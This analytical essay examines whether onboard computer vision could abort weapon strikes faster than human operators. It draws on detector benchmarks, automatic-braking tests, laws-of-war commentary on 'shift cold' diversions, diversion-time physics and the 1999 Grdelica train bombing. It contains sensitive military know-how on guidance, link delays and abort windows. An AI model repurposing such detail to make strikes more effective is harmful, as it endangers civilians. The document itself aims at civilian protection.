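Detection speed depends heavily on the computer and on how accurate the detector has to be. The table gives recent measurements on two Nvidia boards that a drone can carry. The larger board, the Jetson AGX Orin, has about five times the rated computing power of the Jetson Orin Nano.

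| Detector | Computer | Image | Time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (Ning and Vandewalle) | Orin Nano | 640 × 640 pixels, 100 ms exposure | 21 ms | AP50:95 of 6.8%, recall 22% |
| RT-DETR-R18 (Ning and Vandewalle) | Orin Nano | 640 × 640 pixels, 100 ms exposure | 59 ms | AP50:95 of 9.5%, recall 30% |
| RVT-T, for event cameras (Ning and Vandewalle) | Orin Nano | 640 × 640 pixels, 200 ms of events | 136 ms | AP50:95 of 15.6%, recall 37% |
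| RT-DETRv2-S (Farooq and colleagues) | AGX Orin | 1280 pixels | 13 ms | AP50:95 of 20% in colour, 50% in infrared |

Ning and Vandewalle tested three detectors on the same scenes, so their rows show the trade-off between speed and detection directly. The fastest took less than a sixth as long as the slowest but found 22% of the people instead of 37%. The slowest uses an event camera, a sensor in which each pixel reports changes in brightness as they happen, so there is no exposure time during which motion can blur the image. Its advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers simulated the events from the sharp original video. When they darkened the video instead of blurring it, the better ordinary detector outperformed the event-camera detector, with 15.3% against 13.7%.

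The scores in the last row come from different images, so they do not show that Farooq's detector is better. His team also used more training data, starting with a detector already trained on large collections of photographs and adding nine sets of aerial images. Ning and Vandewalle trained theirs from scratch on one set.

Other tests on the Orin Nano support the same conclusion. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for small objects that takes 41 milliseconds per image. An older alternative takes only 24 but scores 4.4 points lower on AP50, a measure of detection accuracy. A 17-millisecond delay hardly matters in a strike, so the extra accuracy is probably worth it.

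Laboratory timings may also understate how long detection takes on a computer that is running other tasks. In the flight tests in *Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025), a detector with an AP50 of 72% took 200 to 400 milliseconds per frame on an Orin Nano under full load. The fastest detector in the table took roughly a tenth as long on the same type of board, although part of the difference may be due to the choice of detector.

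The remaining steps take very little time. The decision rule can be as simple as comparing a confidence score with a threshold. The abort command then travels along a wire to whatever steers or disarms the weapon, normally within a few milliseconds.

### Waiting for more frames

A single detection may be a mistake, so designers often make the computer wait until several frames in a row agree. The time from a person's appearance to the command is then

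machine time = wait for a frame + exposure + processing + (k − 1) × frame interval + command

where k is the number of consecutive detections the rule demands. Processing counts only once, provided the computer finishes each image before the next one arrives.

At 30 frames a second, a system that requires five detections waits up to 33 milliseconds for the first frame and 133 for the other four, or about 167 in all. Farooq's processing time adds 13.5 milliseconds, and exposure and command add a few more, for a total of roughly 190. Because most of that time is spent waiting for confirmation, requiring three detections instead of five would save 67 milliseconds, while a chip twice as fast would save about 7.

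Waiting for several detections in a row seems to make the result much more certain. At 30 frames a second, a detector that reports a person who is not there in 1% of frames raises a false alarm about every three seconds, which would make it useless for calling off attacks. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and the camera could run for about ten years between false alarms.

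But errors in successive frames are correlated, because the frames show the same shadow from nearly the same angle a thirtieth of a second apart. Suppose a false detection repeats in the next frame 90% of the time. The chance that a given frame starts a run of five false detections is then 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.66%. The rule therefore removes only a third of the false alarms, and it still delays detection by 133 milliseconds.

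Truck drivers have complained to US regulators about similar errors, saying that automatic brakes reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing in front of them.

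The same arithmetic applies to missed people. If its misses were independent, a detector with 37% recall would find a person in all five frames only 0.7% of the time, so a rule requiring a detection in every frame would miss almost everyone. It would find the person in at least one of the five frames 90% of the time. Neither figure is realistic, because misses cluster too. Ning and Vandewalle tested three detectors on five recordings, and on one recording all three scored close to zero, so examining more frames would not have revealed a civilian in that scene.

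Extra frames help more when they contain something new. Farooq and his colleagues note that movement is sometimes the only thing that lets people or machines distinguish a tiny person from background noise. Half a second of video can show a woman on the road moving against the gravel, which helps tell her from a rock when a single image isn't enough. The extra frames don't help if she is standing still behind a wall.

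Designers can also set different rules for firing and for stopping. A weapon might need five detections of a truck before it attacks but only one of a person before it breaks off. This removes the 133-millisecond delay from the abort and catches people whom the detector picks up only intermittently, but shadows will trigger more aborts.

### Small, hidden and unfamiliar people

A person filmed from the air may cover very few pixels. One swimmer in Ning and Vandewalle's video measures about 23 by 26 pixels in the full image, and about 8 by 9 after the computer shrinks the image to the size the detector accepts. For people this small, the strict scores fell to 4.6% for the event-camera detector and to 2.4% and 0.7% for the other two.

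Scores this low somewhat overstate the problem. When a person is eight pixels wide, a box three pixels off overlaps the true box by less than half of the area the two cover together, so the test counts a miss even though the detector found the person. To break off an attack, a weapon only needs to detect that someone is near the truck.

Even so, detectors score much lower on small objects. In a preliminary test by Farooq and his colleagues on VisDrone, a widely used set of drone images, their detector scored 54% on large objects, 40% on medium ones and 18% on small ones. They accepted a design that misses tiny people in the background because their drone was meant to read gestures and could not have read the posture of anyone so small. A weapon's designer could not accept such misses so easily. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports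 similar results for another small detector on VisDrone, which scored 20% on the strict measure and 45% on the loose one.

Unfamiliar images can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as small ones. Before training on any aerial images, Farooq's detector scored 61% on ordinary photographs of people, 10% on VisDrone and 3% on infrared images from a drone. Training on VisDrone doubled the VisDrone score but raised the infrared score only to 7%. Adding infrared images to the training raised the infrared score to 53%.

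That jump is good news for military users, whose cameras often work in infrared, but the infrared test images came from the same collection as some of the training images. A better guide to performance in new surroundings is the team's own test set of 104 pictures, with snow, dirt, water and steep viewing angles. The final detector scored 27% on it. Cluttered backgrounds with unfamiliar objects still produced frequent false detections, and when the researchers raised the confidence threshold to remove them, the detector stopped finding distant people.

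Detectors can also miss people who are partly hidden. In *Nighttime Pedestrian Detection Based on Fore-Background Contrast Learning* (2024), the standard detector used as a baseline missed a partly hidden pedestrian, one who appeared very small in the image and one in a badly lit spot. The paper's new detector found all three, but these were a few chosen examples and don't establish a detection rate.

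These are all civilian research systems running on small, cheap computers, and most flew low. FlyPose works at up to 40 metres above the ground. A military drone flies much higher but has a far better lens, which may put more pixels on each person, and its software may also be better. Armed forces rarely publish accuracy figures that could be compared with these.

### Emergency braking

Cars provide better evidence, because many already brake automatically for pedestrians and independent organisations have tested them for years. This braking resembles an automatic abort, since a sensor must detect an unexpected person in the vehicle's path and a computer must apply the brakes without waiting for the driver.

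In ordinary traffic, pedestrian crash avoidance systems work, at least when there is light. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with the system than among cars without it, but no difference on unlit roads at night. In a breakdown from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, cars with the system had 32% fewer crashes in daylight and 33% fewer under artificial light, but there was no difference at speeds of 50 miles an hour or more.

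Track tests help to explain the failure in the dark. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 trials with 212 vehicles from the 2018 to 2023 model years. On average, the cars could brake in time for the mannequin at up to 67 kilometres an hour by day or at night with high beams, but only up to 49 at night with low beams. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the lower figure means that the cars started to brake at little more than half the distance from the mannequin. The delay arises because the sensor picks up the mannequin later, not because the computer is slower at night.

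Even these figures are generous, because the researchers left out trials in which the brakes never came on. That is reasonable in a study of when cars brake, but it means the figure of 49 kilometres an hour covers only cars that detected the mannequin.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 sport utility vehicles at 40 kilometres an hour towards a mannequin on a crossing at night, varying its clothes and the street lighting. The cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%, although all three had similar equipment (cameras, with radar as well in two of them).

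Reflective strips at the joints make a walking person easier for human drivers to recognise. But when the mannequin wore black clothes with such strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down in any trial, under any lighting, although both had braked in some conditions for the same black clothes without strips. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the software detected separate bright pieces instead of one human shape. An error like that would repeat in every frame of the approach, so confirmation over several frames would not have corrected it. It also affects people whom a human driver would have seen more easily than usual, so people cannot predict whom a machine will miss from whom they find hard to see themselves.

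AAA, the American motoring association, reported in *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) that newer cars' systems avoided night-time collisions 60% of the time, up from 0% in its 2019 tests. AAA's *Full Report* (2025) says the cars were tested at 25 miles an hour, with an adult dummy crossing at a right angle. AAA tested only four cars, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. Kidd and Spivey's three cars behaved so differently that testing another four might have given a quite different percentage, but a rise from 0% to 60% is hard to explain by the choice of cars alone. In these tests too, high-visibility clothing sometimes interfered with detection.

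In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a standard for new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the standard requires them to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 miles an hour (72 kilometres an hour). On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for manufacturers to comply from September 2029 to September 2031, and its administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency pointed to tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light.

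The carmakers had lobbied and sued against the standard, so the decision to postpone it was not purely technical. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that Perez (2026) quotes in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the government is delaying the standard while hurrying driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, onto the roads.

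Darkness may impair detection less in weapons than in cars. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) attributes the night-time failures to the usual pairing of an ordinary camera with radar and proposes adding a thermal camera, which many military systems already have. In other respects, detection is easier for cars. Their sensors point along a road at an upright adult a few dozen metres away, and their makers know in advance what the test dummy will look like, whereas weapon makers cannot know how civilians in an enemy's town will appear.

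### A person, a civilian, an excessive loss

Everything so far concerns detecting that a person is present. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also depends on finding that the person is a civilian or otherwise protected, and that the expected harm would be excessive. Faster processing helps with these findings to very different degrees.

A faster computer helps detect whether a person is present because it can examine more frames, or run a larger and more accurate detector, in the same time. Ning and Vandewalle's best detector took 136 milliseconds on a small board, and a more powerful board could run it faster without losing accuracy.

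Speed helps to identify a civilian only when the image contains enough information to do so. A toddler beside the truck is a civilian, and software that can estimate height might establish that from one frame. But an adult in ordinary clothes could be a farmer or a fighter. Kayser and Pletsch (2023) point out in *Increasing complexity*, written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that a person's legal status can change with context and conduct. A man may be a lawful target while he is laying a mine and a protected person after he surrenders. If his status depends on what he does next, the computer has to wait for him to act, just as the pilot would.

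Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) acknowledges that sensors and processors will improve but argues that telling a fighter from a civilian also requires judging intention from clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language. In an air strike, part of this argument also applies to the human crew, who cannot hear a person's voice and can rarely make out a face. But the crew may have background information, such as a radio report that farmers use the road at dawn, which a detector that receives only the image lacks.

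Body language is more promising, because software can estimate posture from the air in a few milliseconds. But Farooq and his colleagues found that their system sometimes missed an outstretched arm when it viewed a person from directly above, and sometimes mistook a background object for an arm. Such errors would matter here because raised hands can mean surrender and a long object in the hands can be a weapon. Research on reading intentions is also at an early stage, even for much simpler cases. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) assembled night-time dashcam footage because so little was known about how well software predicts in the dark whether a pedestrian will cross the road.

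A machine that tries to interpret a scene can lose most of its speed advantage over a human. *Beyond Visual Line of Sight* describes a drone that detected people with its onboard computer, then sent the image over the network to a large language model to describe the context. The paper gives an average of 2.6 seconds for the whole process, although the stages it lists add up to more than 3. Either figure is longer than a surprised driver takes to brake. Newer models and shorter network links will be faster, but a 13-millisecond detector is doing a simpler task than the human it is compared with.

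Judging whether the harm is excessive requires estimating the harm and weighing it against the value of destroying the target. Software can make the estimate. If it detects three people near the truck and calculates that the blast has a 50% chance of killing each of them, the expected loss is 1.5 lives, and the arithmetic takes negligible time. Whether 1.5 lives is too many depends on what destroying the truck is worth at this point in the war. The image doesn't contain that value, so someone has to supply it, however fast the processor is.

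Human Rights Watch adds that a programmer could not set this value in advance for every situation. Kayser and Pletsch, like the ICRC, want people to make such judgements. Jensen's more hopeful view depends on machines gaining better judgement, which faster hardware alone would not provide.

### Stopping for anyone

However, a weapon may not need the two harder findings to stop. Nobody has to prove that the woman beside the truck is a civilian before sparing her. The planners approved the strike on the understanding that nobody was near the truck, and the appearance of any person makes that understanding false. A rule such as "break off if anyone comes within 50 metres" requires only detecting a person, the step machines do fastest.

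The law allows this, since nothing in Article 57 forbids attackers to call off a lawful attack. Many of Human Rights Watch's objections are also weaker here, because they concern machines that wrongly classify an attack as permitted. If a machine mistakes a fighter for a farmer and stops the attack, the attacker loses a missile and an opportunity. That loss may be serious, and an enemy could learn to exploit such mistakes, but the mistake itself kills no civilian provided the weapon comes down somewhere harmless.

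This rule still involves a value judgement, made in advance. Whoever chose the 50 metres decided that destroying this truck was not worth any risk to a bystander, and they might have decided differently for a launcher about to fire on a city. The rule also suits only targets that should have nobody near them, such as a parked vehicle, a radar or an empty bridge. In an attack on a group of fighters, a weapon that broke off for any person would never strike, so the software would have to distinguish fighters from civilians.

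The rule also doesn't make the detector better at finding people. A detection is a reason to stop, but the detectors in the table missed between 63% and 78% of the people in their blurred test scenes, so detecting no one is weak evidence that the road is empty. If a crew watched less carefully because the weapon also had a detector, civilians could be less protected than before.

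## How long a weapon can still be stopped

Spotting the woman beside the truck helps her only if the weapon can still be diverted. Some weapons can't be diverted after launch, while others let an operator intervene until the last few seconds, depending on how sharply the weapon can turn, how long signals take to travel and how many people have to agree.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

A gun crew can stop firing but cannot recall a shell already in the air. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees would take about 55 seconds to reach a target 15 kilometres away, and a bomb dropped from 3,000 metres would take about 25 seconds to fall. A crew watching the target could spot a civilian and decide to call off the attack well within either time, but would have no way to stop the shell or bomb.

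Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, uses an archer to make a similar point in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). She argues that control over a projectile depends partly on the time between a person's decision and its consequences, and on what might change during that time. For most of the history of long-range weapons, she writes, if something did change, the shot landed anyway and people accepted the result as terrible but not immoral.

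Bombs guided by satellite navigation (GPS) have fins that could turn them away, but they steer towards coordinates that the crew entered before release. The US manual on close air support, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-09.3*, rules out redirecting them after release. Some newer bombs combine GPS with a laser seeker, which lets the crew move the aim point during the fall.

Most versions of the American Hellfire missile steer towards a laser spot that someone keeps on the target, so a crew can redirect them by having the spot moved. The AGM-114L "Longbow" carries its own radar instead, which makes it a fire-and-forget weapon, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. A helicopter can fire it and take cover at once, but the crew cannot redirect it if a civilian appears.

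### Moving the laser spot

To divert a laser-guided weapon, the operator moves the laser spot from the target to an empty field, and the weapon follows it. American crews call this "shift cold". Michael Schmitt and Lieutenant Colonel Matthew King write in Just Security, an online law and security journal, that the United States and its partners have used it in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and that the Israeli Air Force uses it too.

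Schmitt and King give flight times from under 30 seconds to over a minute, depending on the weapon and the height and distance of release. In sample radio scripts published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a Hellfire missile flies for 14 seconds and a laser-guided bomb falls for 24. These times are training examples, not measurements, but they suggest how short an ordinary attack can be. A longer flight gives civilians more time to enter the target area and the crew more time to react.

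Switching the laser off is a poor way to abort. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the weapon's path becomes unpredictable if the seeker loses the laser spot. The operator has to keep the laser on and guide the weapon all the way to the new impact point. Smoke, dust or cloud can also block the laser or the crew's view.

According to the same manual, helicopter crews firing several Hellfires should leave at least eight seconds between shots so the operator can move the laser to the next target. Part of that interval allows for the missiles' arrival, so it doesn't measure how quickly someone can move a laser. Still, an operator who needed eight seconds to find and mark an empty field would use more than half of a 14-second flight.

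US commanders do not treat shift cold, the diversion of a weapon already in flight, as a dependable safeguard. The close air support manual calls it "a procedure of last resort" (quoted in Schmitt and King) and tells staff not to present it to decision-makers as a way to reduce civilian harm. Yet the manual's standard attack briefing includes space for a diversion point and when to use it. Crews may therefore prepare to divert a weapon, but planners should not approve a strike because they expect the crew to succeed.

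### Data links and loitering munitions

A data link lets an operator send commands to a weapon in flight. Operators can use a satellite link to give the US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile a new target, for example. The missile flies at roughly 900 kilometres an hour, so it takes more than an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres. That leaves plenty of time to send a command, but operators will only know to send one if a drone or someone on the ground is watching the target and can report that a civilian has appeared.

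A link can also let an enemy take control of the weapon. In *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical legal case from NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), an attacker redirects one missile after learning something new about its target, two states struggle for control of another, and hackers redirect two more. Designers who make a weapon easier to call off therefore have to make sure that only its owner can do so.

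Loitering munitions are small aircraft with a warhead that can circle before diving onto a target. The American Switchblade 600 can fly for about 45 minutes and reach about 25 miles (40 kilometres), according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Its manufacturer, AeroVironment (2020), advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator cancel an attack and commit to it again later. A person has to arm the weapon. The US Air Force's Air University, describing an army live-fire exercise, confirms that operators can wave off a strike in flight if conditions change.

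Unlike the bomb in the opening example, a Switchblade can suspend an attack. If the woman walks on, the operator can try again. When one crew lost contact with its Switchblade, the weapon circled until they regained contact, according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications.

The 45 minutes let the operator watch and wait before committing, but if someone appears during the final dive, the operator has at most the rest of the dive to stop the attack. At an assumed speed of 50 metres a second, a munition covers its last 500 metres in 10 seconds. The operator may also be far away. AeroVironment's *AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone* (2025) announces the first launch from an MQ-9A Reaper drone, with control by satellite, which adds a signal delay.

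### Video, satellites and crew procedure

A drone pilot on another continent sees the target later than a pilot in the aircraft would, because the video has to travel up to a satellite, down to a ground station and through a network. The pilot's command makes the same journey in reverse. Each direction usually takes between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds, according to earlier research cited in Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*. Together, the two delays can add between half a second and two seconds to the time needed to stop an attack.

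Delay also makes people steer worse. Thirtyacre, a retired US Air Force colonel, had 29 fighter pilots fly simulated dogfights with various delays between their controls and the aircraft. He scored their final positions from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 in fights that began at high speed. Pilots often rolled too far because they couldn't yet see the effect of their inputs. Moving a laser spot across a field is much easier than a dogfight, but an operator who overshoots the field has less time left to correct the error.

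A signal needs about a quarter of a second just to reach a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres up, and return to Earth. Satellites in lower orbits shorten this trip. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, tested a low-orbit link on the drone and claims in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that the link significantly reduces delay.

Ground troops can watch an aircraft's video on a receiver, but in their manual the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell them to expect to lose the picture during attacks. The image may freeze, and someone could easily mistake a frozen picture of an empty road for live video. The Joint Chiefs advise troops to check whether the clock on the screen is still running.

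Talking also takes time. Before an attack, the aircrew reads the target's location, elevation and any restrictions back to the controller on the ground, which catches mistakes when a delay does little harm. After release, every exchange uses up some of the weapon's flight time. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word warning takes four seconds to say. The controller may abort at any time, but if another aircraft or a soldier is aiming the laser, the order has to reach them too.

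Asking a superior can take longer than all the other steps in calling off an attack combined. Schmitt and King point out that whoever decides must know the target's military value and the danger to people where the diverted weapon would land, and weigh the two while the weapon is in flight.

US policy gives the operator some freedom to act alone. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which Schmitt and King quote, lets subordinates cancel or suspend an attack because of new information, especially when the commander cannot keep up with the danger to civilians. They generally may not cancel one just because they disagree with how the commander weighed the expected deaths. A civilian nobody expected is new information, but the operator's authority to cancel is much less clear if the commander approved the strike knowing that the civilian might be there.

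### How long it takes to turn away

Suppose the weapon is heading straight for the truck when it starts to turn aside with a constant sideways acceleration *a*. After *t* seconds its sideways speed is *at*. It started with no sideways speed, so the average over that time is half as much, ½*at*. Multiplying the average speed by the time gives the sideways distance *d*:

d = ½at²

Rearranging gives the diversion time:

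t = √(2d/a)

Suppose the impact point has to move 60 metres and the weapon can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. The diversion time is then √(2 × 60 / 20) = √6, or about 2.45 seconds.

This estimate is somewhat optimistic. Fins take a moment to move, and a weapon near the end of its flight may be too slow to turn that hard. Bombs are generally less agile than missiles, and one that could accelerate sideways at only 5 metres per second squared would need 4.9 seconds to move the same 60 metres.

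The necessary distance also depends on the warhead. Schmitt and King compare the Hellfire, whose warhead often weighs less than 20 pounds (9 kilograms), with a 2,000-pound (900-kilogram) bomb, which has to land much farther away to spare the same people.

The distance a weapon can be diverted grows with the square of the time left, so a late command diverts it very little. With 2.45 seconds left, the weapon in the example can be diverted 60 metres, but with half that time it can be diverted only 15. A 15-metre shift might save someone behind a wall, or it might bring the explosion closer to someone else.

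### The operator and the machine compared

Assume that a remote operator needs 1.8 seconds to notice the civilian, decide and move the control. This is slightly longer than a surprised driver takes to brake. Assume also that the satellite link adds 1.2 seconds, split equally between the video and the command. The operator's stopping time is then

1.8 + 1.2 + 2.45 = 5.45 seconds.

The last abort point is 3.05 seconds before impact. The operator has to move the control by then, because the command takes 0.6 seconds to reach the weapon and the weapon takes another 2.45 seconds to turn.

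A computer on the weapon has no satellite link to wait for. If it needs 0.3 seconds from the civilian's appearance to the command, a little more than the fifth of a second worked out for a fast detector, its stopping time is

0.3 + 2.45 = 2.75 seconds.

The operator can stop the strike if the civilian appears more than 5.45 seconds before impact, and the machine can stop it if she appears more than 2.75 seconds before. The machine's speed therefore changes the outcome only for people who appear in the 2.7 seconds between those limits. If civilians were equally likely to appear at any moment of a 20-second flight, 13.5% would appear in that period, 73% early enough for the operator to stop the strike, and about 14% too late for either.

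The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the flight at 20 seconds.

| Assumption | Operator's stopping time | Machine's stopping time | Only the machine is in time | Neither is in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.45 s | 2.75 s | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| No link delay (operator in the aircraft) | 4.25 s | 2.75 s | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Link delay of 2 s | 6.25 s | 2.75 s | 17.5% | 13.7% |
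| Diversion of 15 m | 4.22 s | 1.52 s | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Diversion of 240 m | 7.90 s | 5.20 s | 13.5% | 26.0% |
| Operator waits 10 s for a superior's approval | 15.45 s | 2.75 s | 63.5% | 13.7% |

How far a weapon must be diverted does not affect the machine's advantage, because the weapon takes the same time to turn whether a person or a machine gives the command. The distance does determine the share of people who appear too late to be saved. That share nearly doubles when the impact point must move 240 metres instead of 60. A smaller warhead or a more agile weapon can reduce it, but a faster processor cannot.

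Link delay has the opposite effect. It changes the machine's advantage over a human operator, but not the number of people neither can save. Putting the operator in the aircraft removes the link delay, which reduces the machine's advantage by almost half.

Waiting for approval makes the largest difference in the table. The 10-second wait is an assumption, but a radio call, an explanation and an answer could easily take that long. Letting operators abort on their own authority would save those 10 seconds, while replacing the operator and the link with a computer would save 2.7. Much of a machine's apparent speed advantage could therefore come from not waiting for approval, and commanders can shorten that wait without new equipment.

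The length of the flight changes the percentages too. With the original delays, the period when only the machine can react in time makes up 19% of a 14-second Hellfire flight but 4.5% of a one-minute flight. The percentages leave out anyone the sensors never detect, so they are not shares of all civilian deaths.

All these figures depend on the operator and the machine detecting everyone who comes into view. In the example, the machine has enough time to stop the weapon for about 86% of late arrivals and the operator for 73%. To save as many people as the operator, a machine working alone would have to detect about 84 civilians for every 100 that the operator detects. The small detectors described earlier missed most of the people in their blurred test video. A military system may do far better, and operators miss people too, but the machine's extra 2.7 seconds could not make up for detecting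 far fewer people than the operator.

A machine working alongside the operator avoids this trade-off. It can catch people the operator misses and act in the seconds when it is too late for the operator to react, provided the operator keeps watching as carefully as before.

### Finding somewhere for it to land

A diverted weapon still comes down somewhere, usually with a live warhead. If planners have time, they can choose an empty spot near the target beforehand. Schmitt and King note that this is often impossible for targets that have only just appeared, and especially hard in towns. Someone may also have walked onto the spot since the planners checked it.

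Diverting a weapon to an empty car park raises a legal problem, because a car park is a civilian object and attackers may never direct an attack at one. Schmitt and King argue that the diversion continues the original attack rather than starting a new one on the car park. Otherwise, they say, the law would forbid an attacker from sparing a crowd by sending a missile towards a place where fewer people were at risk.

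Adil Haque replied to them in Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*. He agrees with the result but thinks this reasoning would excuse too much. An operator who redirected a missile in flight from an army target to a popular civilian leader would plainly be acting unlawfully, even though the aircraft, missile and crew had not changed.

Haque suggests treating a genuine diversion of a weapon as the cancellation of an attack. The law defines attacks as violence against the adversary, and an operator who only wants to spare civilians is no longer aiming at the adversary. He compares this operator to the pilot of a crippled jet who steers for the least populated ground. In his view, the operator must still minimize any harm where the weapon lands.

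Neither stopping time in the example includes the time needed to choose that place. If the operator needs three seconds to find an empty field, the total rises from 5.45 seconds to 8.45. A computer could compare possible landing places much faster, but it would have to detect people at each one, and if it missed someone at the place it chose, the diversion would kill that person. If the place were chosen before launch, the operator or the computer could turn the weapon without searching, but someone would still need to check that the place was empty.

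## Strikes in which civilians came into view late

Few armed forces publish enough about a strike to show how long civilians were visible before the weapon hit. The bombing of a train in Serbia in 1999 and a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 are exceptions, because journalists and other outsiders re-timed the video or sued to obtain it. In both cases the crew failed to notice people who were already on their screens.

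### The first bomb at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. NATO said Serb forces used the line to supply their units in Kosovo. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing, and the bomb cut one carriage in half. This account comes from the committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to investigate NATO.

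The time of the attack and the number of deaths remain uncertain. The committee put the attack at about 11.40 a.m., but Vreme's *Speed Train 393 Tragedy* (1999), a report from the scene, puts it at 12.20 p.m. The committee counted at least ten deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in NATO Air Campaign* (2000) gives 20, while the Serbian Ministry of Defence's *Twenty Years of Rocketing the Train in Grdelica* lists 15 identified bodies and assumes that more than 50 passengers died.

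The next day General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, showed reporters the cockpit video. He said the pilot was many miles away, watching his aim point on a five-inch screen, when the train came into view less than a second before impact. The bomb was "locked" by then and the pilot could not divert it. If Clark was right, no person or machine could have turned the bomb far enough in that time.

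Nine months later the German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau reported that NATO had shown the video at three times normal speed, which made the attack look unavoidable, according to CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?*. In Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*, NATO spokesman Jamie Shea says that analysts watched tape speeded up because they had so much to review each day.

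The newspaper's Arnd Festerling had noticed that the train on the tape was moving impossibly fast. It clearly enters the picture 2.3 seconds before the impact, which implied a speed of 300 kilometres an hour. He assumed that the real train was doing 100 at most, which would mean that the tape was running at least three times too fast and that the real interval was at least 6.9 seconds. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), which opposed the war, quotes his calculation. The train's driver, Goran Mikić, has since told Vreme that he was travelling at 65 kilometres an hour. At that speed the train would have needed 10.6 seconds to cover the same distance, so either Festerling overestimated the distance or the tape was running even faster than he thought.

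The committee used a technical report by another German, Ekkehard Wenz, who also argued that the crew had much longer than NATO claimed. The committee concluded that even on Wenz's timing, the person guiding the bomb had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability" to react. Wenz believed that the crew had hit the train on purpose. The committee rejected this because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight.

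Clark's figure and the re-timed video may measure different things. The train could have been on screen for seven seconds while the person guiding the bomb noticed it only in the last one. The committee found that this person failed to recognise the arrival of the train, which fits this reading. Recognition alone would then have taken about six seconds, four times as long as a surprised driver needs to see an obstacle and brake.

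A computer checking the whole picture might have flagged the train within a fraction of a second. If the bomb needed 4.9 seconds to move 60 metres, like the less agile bomb in the earlier example, an alert person in the aircraft would have needed about 6.7 seconds to stop the attack, and a machine about 5.2. The 6.9 seconds of warning would have left the person about 0.2 seconds to spare and the machine about 1.7. Faster recognition could have saved the passengers from the first bomb, provided that someone could still steer it.

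Clark said that nobody could have diverted the bomb. But the committee noticed that the aiming point drops a couple of feet in the last few seconds before impact, which suggests that the bomb was still taking corrections, although moving it clear of the train would have required a far larger correction. Accounts also differ on how the bombs were guided. The committee calls them laser-guided, while the US deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, called them electro-optically guided, meaning that they steer by a camera image.

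Giugni (2024), in training slides on the laws of war for an Australian audience, asks what could have prevented the deaths. Somebody might have prevented them by looking along the track. At 65 kilometres an hour, the train was about 540 metres from the bridge thirty seconds before impact. Clark invited reporters to stare at the aim point and see how easily they would miss the train, which is a good reason to have a second person or sensor watch the track.

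### The second bomb

Clark said the pilot knew he had hit the train but believed he still had to destroy the bridge. The pilot circled back and aimed at the end of the bridge opposite the one the train had come from. Smoke and cloud covered the target, and the first explosion had pushed the train forward, so the second bomb hit it too.

Reaction time cannot explain this. Mikić remembers perhaps five minutes between two of the explosions, although he counts three explosions and the committee counts two. Even if the interval was much shorter, the crew had time to fly round and choose a new aim point. They already knew that a passenger train was on or beside the bridge, so they didn't need a faster detector to find it. The committee gives the bridge's length as about 50 metres, so aiming at the other end can't have moved the bomb far from the passengers.

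The committee's members disagreed about whether releasing the second bomb was reckless, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate either release. They also found no reason to investigate commanders. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the UN Security Council in June 2000 that she accepted this advice, according to Amnesty International.

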